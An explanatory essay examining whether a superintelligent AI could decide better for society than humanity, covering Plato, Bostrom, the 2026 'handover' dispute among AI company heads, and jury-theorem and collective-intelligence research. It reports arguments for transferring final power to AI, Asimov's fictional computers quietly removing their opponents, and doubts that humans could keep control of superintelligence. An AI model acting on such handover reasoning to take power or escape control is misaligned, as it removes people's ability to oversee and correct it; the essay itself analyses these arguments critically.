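# Could a superintelligent system make better decisions for society than all humans combined?

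## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and some who write about it, believe that AI systems will one day make better decisions for society than people can, and that people should then let them do so. The boldest version is that a single AI system would make better decisions than humanity as a whole, meaning every parliament, court, market, laboratory and newspaper working together. The idea dates back at least to Plato, who argued for the rule of the wise in the fourth century BC. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies began to quarrel publicly about it, under the name "handover".

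The claim combines three questions that can easily have different answers: whether a superintelligent system would decide better, whether anyone could know that it did, and whether deciding better would entitle it to rule. For example, a patient may be sure that her doctor understands her illness better than she does and still refuse the operation, and a doctor who operated anyway would be committing assault.

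### The vocabulary

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the debate's language, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's illustration is a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so well that the whole far outperforms any thinking system that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals. (Extra time would not bring a chimpanzee to calculus.)

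These forms matter because the claim compares the system with humanity as a whole, and Bostrom's general definition does not quite do that. It sets the bar at human performance, which most readers will take to mean the performance of individuals, including very good ones. A system could clear that bar in every field and still fall short of what people achieve through their institutions. One mind running ten thousand times faster than a person does about as much thinking in a day as ten thousand people, which is the staff of a mid-sized government ministry. Its owners could run many copies, but the result would then depend on how well the copies worked together.

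Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, with its institutions, to solve problems or judge correctly, as distinct from the ability of its members. A group can do better or worse than its members would alone. Firms build airliners that no single engineer could design in full, but a committee of brilliant people can reach a decision that each of them privately thinks is bad.

A singleton, also Bostrom's term, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a democratic world government, a global tyranny or a machine. Handover is the deliberate transfer of final decision-making power over society from humans to AI. A minister who follows an AI system's flood forecasts has not handed over final power as long as she can ignore the forecasts and voters can dismiss her. Handover would not necessarily create a singleton, because different countries could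 each hand power to a different system.

Lastly, alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals that the people concerned intend or would endorse. It is separate from intelligence, since a system may be very good at achieving goals that nobody wanted.

### Three meanings of "better"

Suppose a government has to decide what to do about a valley that floods every few years.

An AI system might find better ways to reach a goal the government has already set. If the goal is to save as many lives as possible on a given budget, a levee in one place may save more than a levee in another, and engineers can demonstrate it. Or the system might choose better goals. It might conclude that the government should care more than it does about the valley's farms, or about people who are not yet born, and engineers can't settle whether that is right. A decision can also be considered better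 because the right people made it. If the residents vote to stay and accept the risk, many observers would call that the better decision even if a wiser authority would have moved everyone out, because the valley is the residents' home and they bear the risk.

Much of the recent excitement about AI concerns how well it can reach a given goal. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, announced that he had guided the company's model Claude through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) describes the hypothesis as widely considered the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics. Mathematicians had set the goal of proving it long before Claude existed, and they agree on what would count as a proof. The proof is therefore very little evidence about whether the same system would choose good goals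 for the valley.

On the third meaning, a decision is better only if it is made by those entitled to make it. Supporters of handover would therefore be arguing in a circle if they cited the system's better decisions as proof that it is entitled to make them. Their argument must use "better" to mean better means, better ends or both, and add entitlement as a separate premise.

### Five premises

With that settled, the argument runs as follows.

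1. Capacity: the system reasons better than humanity's institutions together.
2. Answers: some collective decisions are better than others.
3. Information: the system can obtain the knowledge that good decisions need.
4. Aims: the system would pursue the right ends.
5. Authority: deciding better justifies giving the system the power to decide.

Therefore society should give it that power.

Supporters cannot drop Answers, Aims or Authority. Without Answers, no collective decision would be better than another, so no system could decide better than humans do. A modest version of Answers is enough to start with, since someone can believe that a policy that causes a famine is worse than one that prevents it without believing that every question has a single best solution. Without Aims, the other premises count against the supporters' conclusion, because a more capable system pursues a bad end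 more effectively. Without Authority, the other four premises could show at most that the system would be an extraordinarily good adviser, not that it should have power.

Supporters could accept a weaker version of Capacity more easily than of any other premise, even though Capacity is what makes the argument dramatic. Real decisions seldom come from humanity at its collective best. They come from tired cabinets, or from agencies that a lobby has captured. An AI system that reasoned no better than a good civil service, but took no bribes and never got tired, might still improve on that. Proving that no machine could outthink all of humanity would therefore refute the boldest form of the claim, but not a more modest case for handover. Supporters could also accept a weaker version of Information, because existing institutions act on patchy knowledge too, and the system would only have to know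 enough to beat them. The modest case requires only some mix of reasoning and knowledge that would in practice produce better decisions than people now get.

A further condition is that people must be able to know whether the five premises are true. All five could be true without anyone being in a position to know it, and whoever decides on a handover has to act on the evidence available at the time. If the handover is hard to undo, a mistake about Aims would be the worst kind.

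### From Plato to Bostrom

Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, contains an early but well-developed version of the argument. Plato holds that ruling is a skill, like medicine or navigation. A skill serves the good of whatever it works on, so a physician, acting as a physician, seeks the patient's health and not the fee. Few people master a difficult skill. A city therefore does best when those few govern it, and its troubles will not end until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy. Plato compares the alternative to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has studied navigation, and they deny that anyone could teach it. They call the one person on board who watches the stars and the winds a useless stargazer.

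Most of the five premises are already in Plato. His version of the Answers premise rests on his belief in a Form of the Good, a standard of goodness that is independent of anyone's opinion and that a trained mind can come to know. The Aims premise worried him much more than it worries some of his successors. He remarks that some people are both clever and wicked, and that the sharper their sight, the more harm they do. So he does not pick his rulers for intelligence alone. They spend ten years on mathematics, five on philosophical argument and fifteen in lesser offices before they may govern at fifty. He also forbids them private property and families of their own, to remove the usual temptations.

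Plato has more trouble justifying the philosopher's authority. A navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers (or the owner) choose which port. Plato has to answer that the philosopher also knows which ports are worth reaching, so his argument depends heavily on the Form of the Good.

In the *Laws*, his last work, Plato more or less gave up on finding a human fit to rule, writing that no one can hold unchecked power over all human affairs without becoming arrogant and unjust. He tells a myth in which the god Kronos, who understood this, set spirits of a higher kind to rule over cities, much as people put herdsmen, not goats, in charge of goats. Since no such spirits were available, Plato settled for the rule of law. A modern supporter of handover could say that people are now building the kind of ruler Plato lacked.

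In the middle of the twentieth century, writers began to imagine a machine as the better decision-maker. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers run the world economy and quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence, for humanity's own good. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines, and so would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, trace today's debate to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 predicted a "Singularity" at which AI would rapidly surpass human intelligence, leaving people either dead or with superhuman servants. Farrell and Shalizi think it is a scandal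 that this dream still shapes discussion.

Bostrom came closest to restating Plato's step from knowledge to deference. He argued in his 2014 book that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be truer than its makers' on most topics, and that people should therefore defer to its opinion whenever feasible. He called this the principle of epistemic deference. He applied it narrowly, to the problem of choosing a goal for an AI when the people choosing may be wrong about ethics, and much of the book is a warning about what would happen if they got the goal wrong. Deferring to a superintelligence's opinion also falls short of giving it power. Still, anyone who accepts both the principle and the premise of Authority must also accept handover.

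### Alexander's case for handover

In October 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended that conclusion, or something close to it, in *Against Against Handover*. As Parekh's newsletter piece *AI* (2026) explains, Alexander begins by separating two views that critics lump together. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects it. "Handoverism", which Alexander finds plausible, keeps human interests first and holds that putting aligned AI systems in control may be the best way to serve them.

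One of his arguments is that the state is a service provider, supplying safe streets, working courts and mended roads, and that people can automate it like any other. Customers do not usually insist on a human being behind a service if a machine does it better. Few people miss the clerks who once kept bank ledgers by hand, for example. By the same reasoning, people have no need to insist on human ministers.

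The comparison fits much of what governments do. Assessing taxes and issuing licences are services, and a citizen who gets the right answer quickly has little to complain about. The comparison also makes the premise of Authority seem easy to accept, because choosing between two providers requires only a judgement of quality.

But a bank carries out its customers' instructions, whereas a state compels people who never chose it. When people's wishes conflict, a legislature decides which become binding on everyone, including those who voted against them. Supporters might reply that citizens could keep the right to dismiss the system, as customers can change banks. But then citizens would keep final power and the system would work for them, which is not a handover by the definition above. So the service argument seems strongest for automation that falls short of a handover.

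Alexander does go further than that. He sketches five designs for an AI-run society, and *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the boldest, in which people who have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The design depends mostly on that condition, which assumes that the premise of Aims holds and that people could verify it.

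It is hard to say how many people agree with him. Parekh cites an estimate by Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. Teslo based the figure on conversations, not a survey, and had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay. The figure may also combine people who favour rule by AI with people who only think it is inevitable. An engineer at one of the big laboratories told her that it was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in the October lecture behind his *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”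 That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share an intuition that the outcome is inevitable, which is different from agreeing that it is good.

Someone can expect handover, or accept it as the least bad way to survive, without endorsing the five premises. They may even think the machine would govern worse than people do.

### The Axios report and the companies' replies

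In a 25 November report for the news site Axios, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) wrote that a common view inside Anthropic is that people ought to give up part of their decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should, provided it can do so safely. She also cited an old product-vision slide, disclosed in litigation, that described Anthropic's better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

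The sources are anonymous, and "a consensus among some employees" could mean ten people or a thousand. The report also switches between "some decision-making power" and "free will", which are very different things to give up. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued publicly for human control of AI.

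According to Mills, supporters of this view argue that once AI has a proven record of beating every human at curing disease or averting disaster, people who still keep control for themselves are being irrational, and perhaps unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, saying that when statistics show autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all.

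This argument is hard to fault when applied to driving. Everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and cars make millions of comparable journeys, so a regulator can count the deaths per mile for each kind of driver. The analogy therefore supports handing over a task once there is a good record of performance. Government offers few such records, because countries rarely go to war or rewrite their constitutions, the circumstances never repeat, and people disagree about what would count as success. The passenger in a self-driving car also still chooses where to go, and, as with Plato's navigator, knowing the route is different from choosing the destination.

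Amodei's own earlier remarks mostly concern particular tasks. He told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that where lives and safety are at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and direct the humans working on them. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closest to government, because it discusses who gets what, a central political function. It suggests one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps by a standard derived from human values. But Mills also quotes him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some in which people would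 make worse decisions than the machine.

Amodei replied in a long post on X the day the report appeared (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, saying that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-rule. He also said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it carry out a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

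Of the five premises, Amodei was rejecting Authority. He was willing to suppose, at least for the sake of argument, that the central authority decides better, but he denied that this settles who should rule. His distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, but it may not always hold, since an AI that allocates a country's resources carries out a task from beginning to end and also governs. He did not address his previous remarks on the subject (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026), so it remains unclear whether he would count that case as governing or as doing a task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is fair to infer from Amodei's writing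 that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

Two of Amodei's rivals had already opposed handing society over to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at *The New York Times'* DealBook Summit in November. He said the same month that curing cancer in exchange for people losing all agency, control and voice in the future is "a terrible sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on 22 November, in response to the Riemann proof: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted a technology that leaves all humans with more agency. Amodei, without naming anyone, accused some of his competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they praise human control while building the same products as everybody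 else. All three men have an interest in what they say, because they sell AI to a public that is increasingly hostile to it, and Anthropic had listed its shares only a week before the Axios report.

Even taken at face value, the rivals' replies leave much of the argument unchallenged. In his remark about cancer, Altman granted that the machine might deliver the cure but objected to what people would have to give up for it. Wang went further in the post where he rejected handover. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field, and he urged the industry to leave its "default path". That is close to conceding Capacity outright, and it raises the possibility that people could refuse to hand over power and lose it anyway.

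## How can a group know more than its best member?

A group can be right more often than its best member. Suppose five advisers must say whether a levee will survive the winter. Four of them are right 60 per cent of the time on such questions, and the fifth is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and they decide by majority vote, the group is right about 72 per cent of the time. A machine that reasons better than every individual therefore might not reason better than every parliament and laboratory. This makes it harder to establish capacity, the premise that a superintelligent system would reason better than humanity's institutions together.

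The advisers gain because their mistakes partly cancel. People who work on a problem together can also gain when one of them continues from where another got stuck. Both effects occur only under certain conditions, and how hard humanity is to beat depends largely on those conditions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result about voting in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that probability is above one half, and the voters are independent (whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is), then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. This assumes an odd number of voters, to avoid ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*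 (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come up true.

The bias can be very slight. Suppose each voter has a probability p of 51 per cent of being right. Three voters reach a correct majority if all three are right (0.51³, or about 13.3 per cent) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.51² × 0.49, or about 38.2 per cent), which makes 51.5 per cent, only half a point better than one voter alone. With n voters, the share who are right averages 51 per cent, but it varies between questions with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,001 voters this is about 1.6 percentage points, so the one-point margin above half is 0.63 standard deviations, and the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time. For 10,001 voters the standard deviation falls to half a point, so the same margin is two standard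 deviations, and the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right 49 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 10,001 of them is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

Voters don't all need the same ability. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews later versions of the theorem, in which the majority of a very large independent electorate is almost certainly right as long as average competence exceeds one half. In small groups, though, equal votes can make the majority less accurate than the best member. If a doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time joins a panel of ten people who are right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 62 per cent of the time. The panel would do better to weight each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, which is the best weight when voters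 are independent. The doctor's vote then has a weight of 2.2 and each of the others 0.04, so the ten together can't outvote the doctor. It would take about 4,100 independent people of their ability, voting equally, to match the doctor's accuracy.

### Errors that people share

All of this depends on voters being independent, and real voters are not. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but they may still have read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many such common causes, including shared evidence, concepts and methods, and the heat or noise in a courtroom. Because of these, when one voter is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too.

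A very small amount of this does great damage. Suppose the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.01. If one voter is right, the chance that another is right rises from 51 per cent to about 51.5 per cent, which nobody would notice in a real electorate. The variance of the share of correct votes is now

p(1 − p)/n + ρ p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n),

where ρ is the correlation. As n grows, the first term shrinks to nothing, but the second settles at ρp(1 − p), or about 0.0025. The standard deviation therefore never falls below five percentage points. A one-point margin is a fifth of that, and on a normal curve the majority is right about 58 per cent of the time.

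| Voters, each right 51% of the time | Majority correct if independent | Majority correct if errors correlate at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 56% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 58% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 58% |
| 1,000,001 | over 99.9% | 58% |

A million such voters are worth about a hundred independent ones.

In one model, each question comes with shared evidence that raises or lowers everyone's chance of being right together. On 58 per cent of questions, the evidence leaves the average voter more likely to be right than wrong, so a huge crowd almost always gets the answer. The evidence misleads voters on the other 42 per cent, and a huge crowd almost always gets those wrong. The 58 per cent figure assumes that these shifts follow a bell curve, and a different pattern of shared error with the same correlation would give a different ceiling on the crowd's accuracy. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and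 Kai Spiekermann proved a similar version of the jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that larger groups are still more reliable in this version, but their accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points towards the truth, with cases where it points neither way counting half.

Discussion can make each voter a better judge, but it also spreads the same sources around, which makes votes more correlated. Suppose it raises individual accuracy from 51 to 55 per cent and quadruples the correlation from 0.01 to 0.04. The ceiling on the group's accuracy then rises from 58 to about 69 per cent. Discussion can also do harm, as when a confident but ill-informed person persuades the others. Whether it helps depends on whether the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the added correlation.

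### Averaging guesses

To estimate a quantity, such as the cost of a levee, a group can average its members' estimates instead of voting. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected the entries from a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a cattle fair. The median guess was within 0.8 per cent of the true weight.

An exact identity, which the social scientist Scott Page named the diversity prediction theorem, describes what averaging does. Let the guesses be x₁ to xₙ, their average c and the true value t. Each person's error x − t is the sum of two gaps, x − c and c − t. Squaring gives

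(x − t)² = (x − c)² + 2(x − c)(c − t) + (c − t)².

Now average over everyone. The middle term vanishes, because the gaps between the guesses and their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(c − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − c)²,

or, in words, the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the guesses.

If three people guess 80, 110 and 140 for a true value of 100, their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The crowd's average guess is 110, and the squared distances of the individual guesses from it are 900, 0 and 900, which average 600. Subtracting 600 from 700 gives 100, which matches the crowd's squared error because 110 is 10 away from the true value.

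So the error of a crowd's average guess is never larger than the average error of its members. But the crowd is not guaranteed to beat its best member. In this example, the person who guessed 110 did as well as the crowd. If the highest guess had been 125, the average would have been 105, and the crowd would have beaten everyone in it. Whether the crowd beats its best member depends on how the errors fall on either side of the truth.

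Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls it a "mathematical fact" that diversity matters as much as accuracy in collective predictions. The two terms have equal weight in the formula, but a group can't change one without changing the other. If the third person had guessed 200 instead of 140, diversity would have risen from 600 to 2,600, but the crowd's guess would have worsened from 110 to 130. Diversity helps when some people guess too high and others too low. If everyone tends to overestimate by 10, averaging removes the scatter in their guesses but not the shared error of 10.

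### Taking turns at a problem

Voting and averaging combine answers that people already have. The best-known result on problems where people must first find an answer comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), popularly summarized as "diversity trumps ability".

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- All solvers score the possible solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is best.
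- A solver never makes a solution worse, and gains nothing by trying again at the point where they stopped.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.
- Members of a team take turns, each starting from where the last one stopped, until nobody can go further.

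Hong and Page proved that, under these conditions, there are numbers N₁ and N for which a team of N₁ solvers drawn at random from the pool outperforms the N₁ best solvers from a larger random draw of N.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Álvaro Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example. Four plans, A, B, C and D, score 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Of three solvers, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, Ann can turn A into B and C into D, Ben can only turn B into C, and Cal can only turn A into B. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann scores 0.75 and the other two 0.69, so Ann is the best solver. But starting from A, she gets to B and stops, and any number of copies of her would stop there too. Ann and Ben together can go from A to B to C to D, so they reach the best plan from any starting point.

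The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem contains little more than this. In her example, each throw of a die picks one of six solvers. Fifty throws will very probably pick every solver at least once, so the random team has everyone it needs. If you throw the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best picks, you get fifty copies of the single best solver, who gets stuck. The result depends on an unlimited supply of identical copies, which no employer has. Thompson also found that the theorem needs a further condition, that every solution has a different score. Otherwise, the team may keep swapping one solution for another of equal value and never improve.

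Thompson also attacked Hong and Page's simulation. In it, each solver searched for the highest of 2,000 random values, using an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which makes 6,840 possible solvers. A team of ten chosen at random usually beat a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

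Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 and Daniel Singer in 2019. Singer argued that Hong and Page had used a poor measure of diversity, and that a better one would restore their explanation. Their measure counts the positions at which two lists differ, so the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different although they contain the same steps. Ten solvers can get the maximum diversity score with only ten step lengths between them. Thompson printed the teams from one run of her own simulation, and they fit Singer's argument fairly well. Her ten best solvers had 10 different step lengths between them and her ten random solvers had 19 of the possible 20, so the random team in that run had more ways of getting unstuck.

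Singer's reply supports an explanation of the simulation, but not the broad slogan that diversity trumps ability. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models don't reliably show when. The kind of task seems to matter a good deal. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), earlier research had found that diversity was more important for estimating quantities, and ability for difficult technical and mathematical problems. It is still plausible that the best individuals often think alike, so a team of them may get stuck in the same place.

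### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), which reports two studies with 699 people in total.

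In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over scarce resources, and then played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and its correlation with success at draughts was 0.52. The correlation for members' average intelligence was only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, ended with an architectural design task and found much the same factor.

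Across both studies, the group factor correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the cleverest member's intelligence. It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. Groups with more women scored higher, apparently in large part because the women did better on the eyes test.

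Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017, after running three studies with 312 people. They found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, a figure that *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) also reports. Their other main finding, given in the blog post *Want a smart team?* (2017), was that neither turn-taking nor the number of women determined how well a group did.

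The two sides have since pooled different data. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of this factor was how well members collaborated, followed by their individual skill. But the team, which included Woolley, drew only on studies that used its own online tests, and about half of those studies were unpublished. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) searched more widely. They found that every attempt to reproduce the factor by researchers unconnected with Woolley had failed at least in part, while every attempt by her collaborators had succeeded. In their analysis, the factor correlated 0.26 with performance on a separate task, compared with 0.06 for average IQ. But the IQ figure came from only five samples,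 and most of the studies were too small to be reliable.

More recent work suggests that a single factor is too simple. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found two factors in a small study of 29 student groups. Woolley herself helped to reanalyse the 22 studies, and *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) now favours a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

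All these scores compare groups with other groups, so even the original finding doesn't show that a good group beats its best member. The better-supported lesson for Capacity is that how people work together affects the result. A society's collective intelligence therefore depends partly on its institutions, which people can improve without becoming cleverer.

### From clever groups to democracy

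In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore uses several of these results to argue for democracy. She argues that democratic decisions have two stages. In the first, citizens deliberate, looking for good options and finding the flaws in bad ones. Here she relies on Hong and Page. Nobody can know which experiences will matter for the questions a country will face in ten years, so the safest way to get a diverse group is to include everyone, or a random sample when everyone is too many. In the second stage citizens vote, and here she relies on the jury theorem and the benefits of averaging. Landemore concludes that rule by the many is likely to be wiser than rule by a few, even when the few are individually more able.

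The following numbers are invented to favour her argument. Suppose a ruling class of experts are each right 55 per cent of the time but went to the same universities, so their errors correlate at 0.1. By the same calculation as before, even a very large council of them is right only about 62 per cent of the time. A public whose members are each right only 52 per cent of the time, but whose errors correlate at 0.01, does better than the experts and is right about 66 per cent of the time.

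Romaniega thinks Hong and Page's theorem can't support Landemore's conclusion. The solvers in the theorem all agree on what counts as an improvement, whereas citizens often disagree about that. Under the theorem's assumptions, the random team also always reaches the correct answer unanimously, unlike a parliament. Romaniega adds that ability matters more than diversity under more realistic assumptions, and that the theorem, properly applied, would support a form of rule by the competent.

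In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voting doesn't cancel out the errors of uninformed voters, because they make systematic mistakes, for example about how economies work. He is responding to the "miracle of aggregation", an argument sometimes used to defend democracy. Suppose 98 per cent of voters know nothing and choose at random, while 2 per cent know the right answer. In a large electorate the random votes split almost evenly, so the informed minority decides the result. But a small bias among the uninformed can change that result. If 52 per cent of them vote for the wrong option, their votes give it a lead of almost four percentage points, and the informed voters can make up only two.

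*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) partly supports Brennan. Its author calculates that, before anything is known about the voters, the theorem's conditions are highly unlikely to hold for a large electorate with equal votes, but almost certain to hold if more competent voters get suitably more weight. Brennan concludes that the knowledgeable should have more power, a view known as epistocracy.

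Brennan seems right that the miracle fails if voters share a bias, and only evidence about actual voters can show whether they do. But experts have fashions and blind spots too, and an electorate consisting only of experts might share more of them. It also isn't obvious how to identify competent voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of excluding citizens without a university education, who might be just as competent as the rest, so excluding them could lower the electorate's collective accuracy. Landemore's supporters can't use the jury theorem alone to favour the public over experts, because a council of experts can use it too, as Steingrüber and Baum (2025) observe in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*.

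### Where a single judge could do better

A large group is easiest for a single judge to beat when its members share the same errors. If each member is right 51 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. If their errors correlate at 0.01, a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time beats a group of any size. The judge needs only to be less exposed to whatever misleads the whole group, not better informed than everyone combined. An AI system that learned mostly from human writing may be less exposed to some of those influences, such as the mood of a particular election, but just as exposed to others.

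A judge could also use the group's knowledge better than a vote does. Equal votes don't reflect how much each person knows about the question. A judge with good records of who had been right about what could give more weight to the people with better records on similar questions. If people always overestimated by 10, it could subtract 10. The judge would need honest answers as well as these records, so it would still depend on the group even if it outperformed it.

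Page's first condition for a group's advantage in problem-solving is that no individual can always find the best solution. He notes that a random team won't beat a team of the best solvers if the best solver succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. A system that capable would not need Ben's help, but it would have to be that capable on the problem at hand. A system that finds nearly every proof may still fail to solve the problem of the valley that floods.

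Copying the system does not get around this. Ten thousand copies that make the same mistakes are no better than one, just as two hundred Anns get no further than B. To benefit from having more than one system, the owners would need versions that make different mistakes, perhaps because they learned from different evidence. The owners would then be running a group, and would have to decide how to weight each version's answer and what to do when the versions disagree.

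## Can one system judge better than all of humanity together?

Claiming that a system is more intelligent than humanity combined requires a unit of measurement, and there is no obvious one. One candidate is the total amount of thinking, by which 800,000 of Bostrom's fast simulated brains would match eight billion people. But people spend most of their thinking on their own work, meals and families. Only a small community ever worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and a ministry might assign six people to a valley that floods. On any single question, a system competes only with the people working on it, so humanity is much easier to beat than its total population would imply.

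Deciding for a whole society differs from answering a single question because all the questions arise at once. People work on millions of problems in parallel and notice things in billions of places. A farmer in a valley, for example, sees the river rising before any ministry does. A system might beat the experts on each question taken separately and still be unable to keep up with all of them, or lack local information like the farmer's.

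Humanity also pursues many aims, so it can't be scored on a single scale. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, goes further in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, arguing that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, rather than a measurable quantity, and that comparing machines with people is therefore "a fool's errand". He is probably right that no single number could settle the matter. But the premise of Capacity requires only that the system reach better answers than human institutions do, and on some questions people agree closely enough about what counts as a right answer to make the comparison.

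### Weyl's existing superintelligences

The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has been around for thousands of years. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples because they can do things no person can do alone. In a lecture at the Columbia Data Science Institute in December 2025, he also included markets and said "we are the superintelligence".

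One of Weyl's examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Factories gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers used it to improve their own steps without anyone having to understand the whole car. Another example is the story of the emperor's new clothes. Everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't know that everyone else sees it too until a child laughs in public. Weyl calls this common knowledge, and thinks groups need it to act together. A cleverer spectator would not have helped, because everyone could already see that the emperor was naked.

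Weyl also wants to judge a system less by whether it can complete a task as a human would than by whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to what it learns. He thinks engineers make digital systems dangerous by separating them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

The disagreement is partly about words. Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as one that far exceeds any existing system, which rules out today's markets and parliaments. These institutions are superhuman whether or not they meet his definition, but another system could still outperform them. Weyl thinks that censorship in China and social media in the West have damaged common knowledge, so even in his view the existing superintelligence is impaired.

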